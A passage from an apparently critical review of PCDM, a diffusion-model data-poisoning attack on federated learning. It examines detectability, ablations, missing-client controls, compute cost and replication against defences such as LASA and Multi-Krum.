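A flat plot can't establish that. The network for Fashion-MNIST has about 29,000 weights, and the plot keeps only the two directions in which the updates vary most. Honest clients differ a lot in those directions, because their data differ, so a small but consistent effect of poisoning is likely to lie elsewhere. Suppose the poisoned updates differ from honest ones by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 10,000 independent directions. No single direction would reveal the difference, but a test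 that combined them all would separate the groups by

0.1 · √10,000 = 10 standard deviations.

The hard part is that the server would have to know or learn which directions to examine. Bareilles and colleagues point out that the enormous number of dimensions makes malicious updates difficult to identify and gives attackers many directions to choose from.

In a 20-client test from the 2024 study, the spread of clients' updates in two dimensions distinguished VagueGAN's malicious clients from honest ones, although the malicious clients' average positions looked normal. Over 80 rounds, each malicious client's updates stayed within about 0.9 to 1.4 units of their own centre, compared with 3.3 to 8.3 units for honest clients.

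The eight detectors and three aggregation rules cover several kinds of distance, direction and density, so it would be meaningful if none of them caught PCDM. But the Multi-Krum result suggests that distance did separate many of the updates. A direct test would be to train a classifier on updates of known origin and check whether it sorts updates from new clients better than chance.

### What the vector adds

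Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Data from a standard diffusion model had little effect on the easier datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. They attribute this drop to the small amount of data each client has for training a generator. PCDM without its poisoning vector made noisier pictures, and adding the vector increased the damage on every dataset, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

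So the vector has an effect, even though the theory offered for it doesn't hold. The vectors that Sun and colleagues recommend also have an average more than twice the full brightness range of an image on the usual scale, and an expansion for small vectors is of little use at that size.

The paper also says that the vector makes the attack stealthier. This is hard to reconcile with its sensitivity tests on Fashion-MNIST, in which stronger vectors pushed the malicious updates further from the honest ones. The distances stayed below a cut-off that the paper gives as safe for the attacker, but that does not show that the vector made the attack stealthier.

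### If the malicious clients had stayed at home

In the 0% column of these tests, all 100 clients contribute real data. When 30 of them are malicious, the shared model is exposed to poison and also loses 30% of its real training images, which leaves 350 per class for CIFAR-100 instead of 500. Accuracy would probably fall a little even if those 30 clients had just dropped out.

The obvious control is to train with the 70 honest clients alone and count only the further loss as damage from the poison, but Sun and colleagues don't report it. Xu, Huang and colleagues mention the same effect when explaining why even the best defence leaves a small gap, saying that the malicious clients' data would have helped if nobody had attacked.

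Other experiments give a rough idea of its size. Xu, Zhang and Hu included crude attacks in which malicious clients sent random numbers or very noisy updates. LASA should filter these out almost completely, leaving something close to a network with a quarter of its clients missing. For Fashion-MNIST, the 2024 study reports accuracy with 30% of clients malicious, after its defence had removed nearly all of them. The table compares these estimates with the losses from PCDM at 30%, in percentage points.

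| Dataset | Estimated loss from missing clients | Loss with PCDM, plain average | Loss with PCDM, LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.8 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 2.8 |

The estimates come from slightly different set-ups, and the two CIFAR figures are for 25% malicious clients, not 30%. They still show that missing data explains little of the damage under plain averaging, so the poison itself must cause most of it. With LASA on CIFAR-100, though, missing data could account for most of the 2.8 points, in which case LASA removed nearly all the harm it could have.

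### Cost on a small device

Sun and colleagues present PCDM as light enough for phones and cameras, but they timed it on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. Training the generator and making 3,000 CIFAR-10 samples took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 for a standard diffusion model and 189 for VagueGAN. Peak memory was about 3.4 gigabytes, the same as for the standard model, because taking fewer steps doesn't shrink the network. A client with an equal share of CIFAR-10 would need only 500 samples, which would save some time.

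Most of PCDM's 211 seconds is probably spent on training. PCDM uses 20 noise steps by default. If the standard model used the usual 1,000 steps and trained for as long as PCDM, the timings imply that each model trained for about 186 seconds and that nearly all the time PCDM saved was in generation. DDIM has made generation faster in a similar way since 2020 without retraining, so a standard model with DDIM would have been a fairer comparison.

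Sun and colleagues suggest that a powerful server could train the generator for malicious clients with weak devices and then send it to them. That may well work, but it drops their earlier assumption that these clients use no outside resources.

### Replications and newer defences

No independent replication of PCDM seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Replication matters more than usual because the same group designed the attack, its closest rival and the detector that had worked best against that rival. Repeating the CIFAR-100 comparison with VagueGAN ten times on one network would settle most of the doubt about which attack does more damage.

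*EnCAgg* (2026), published in the same month as PCDM, defends against dynamic model poisoning by grouping clients' updates into clusters. In model poisoning, attackers alter the updates themselves, while PCDM's clients train honestly on poisoned data, so a defence that works against one may not work against the other.
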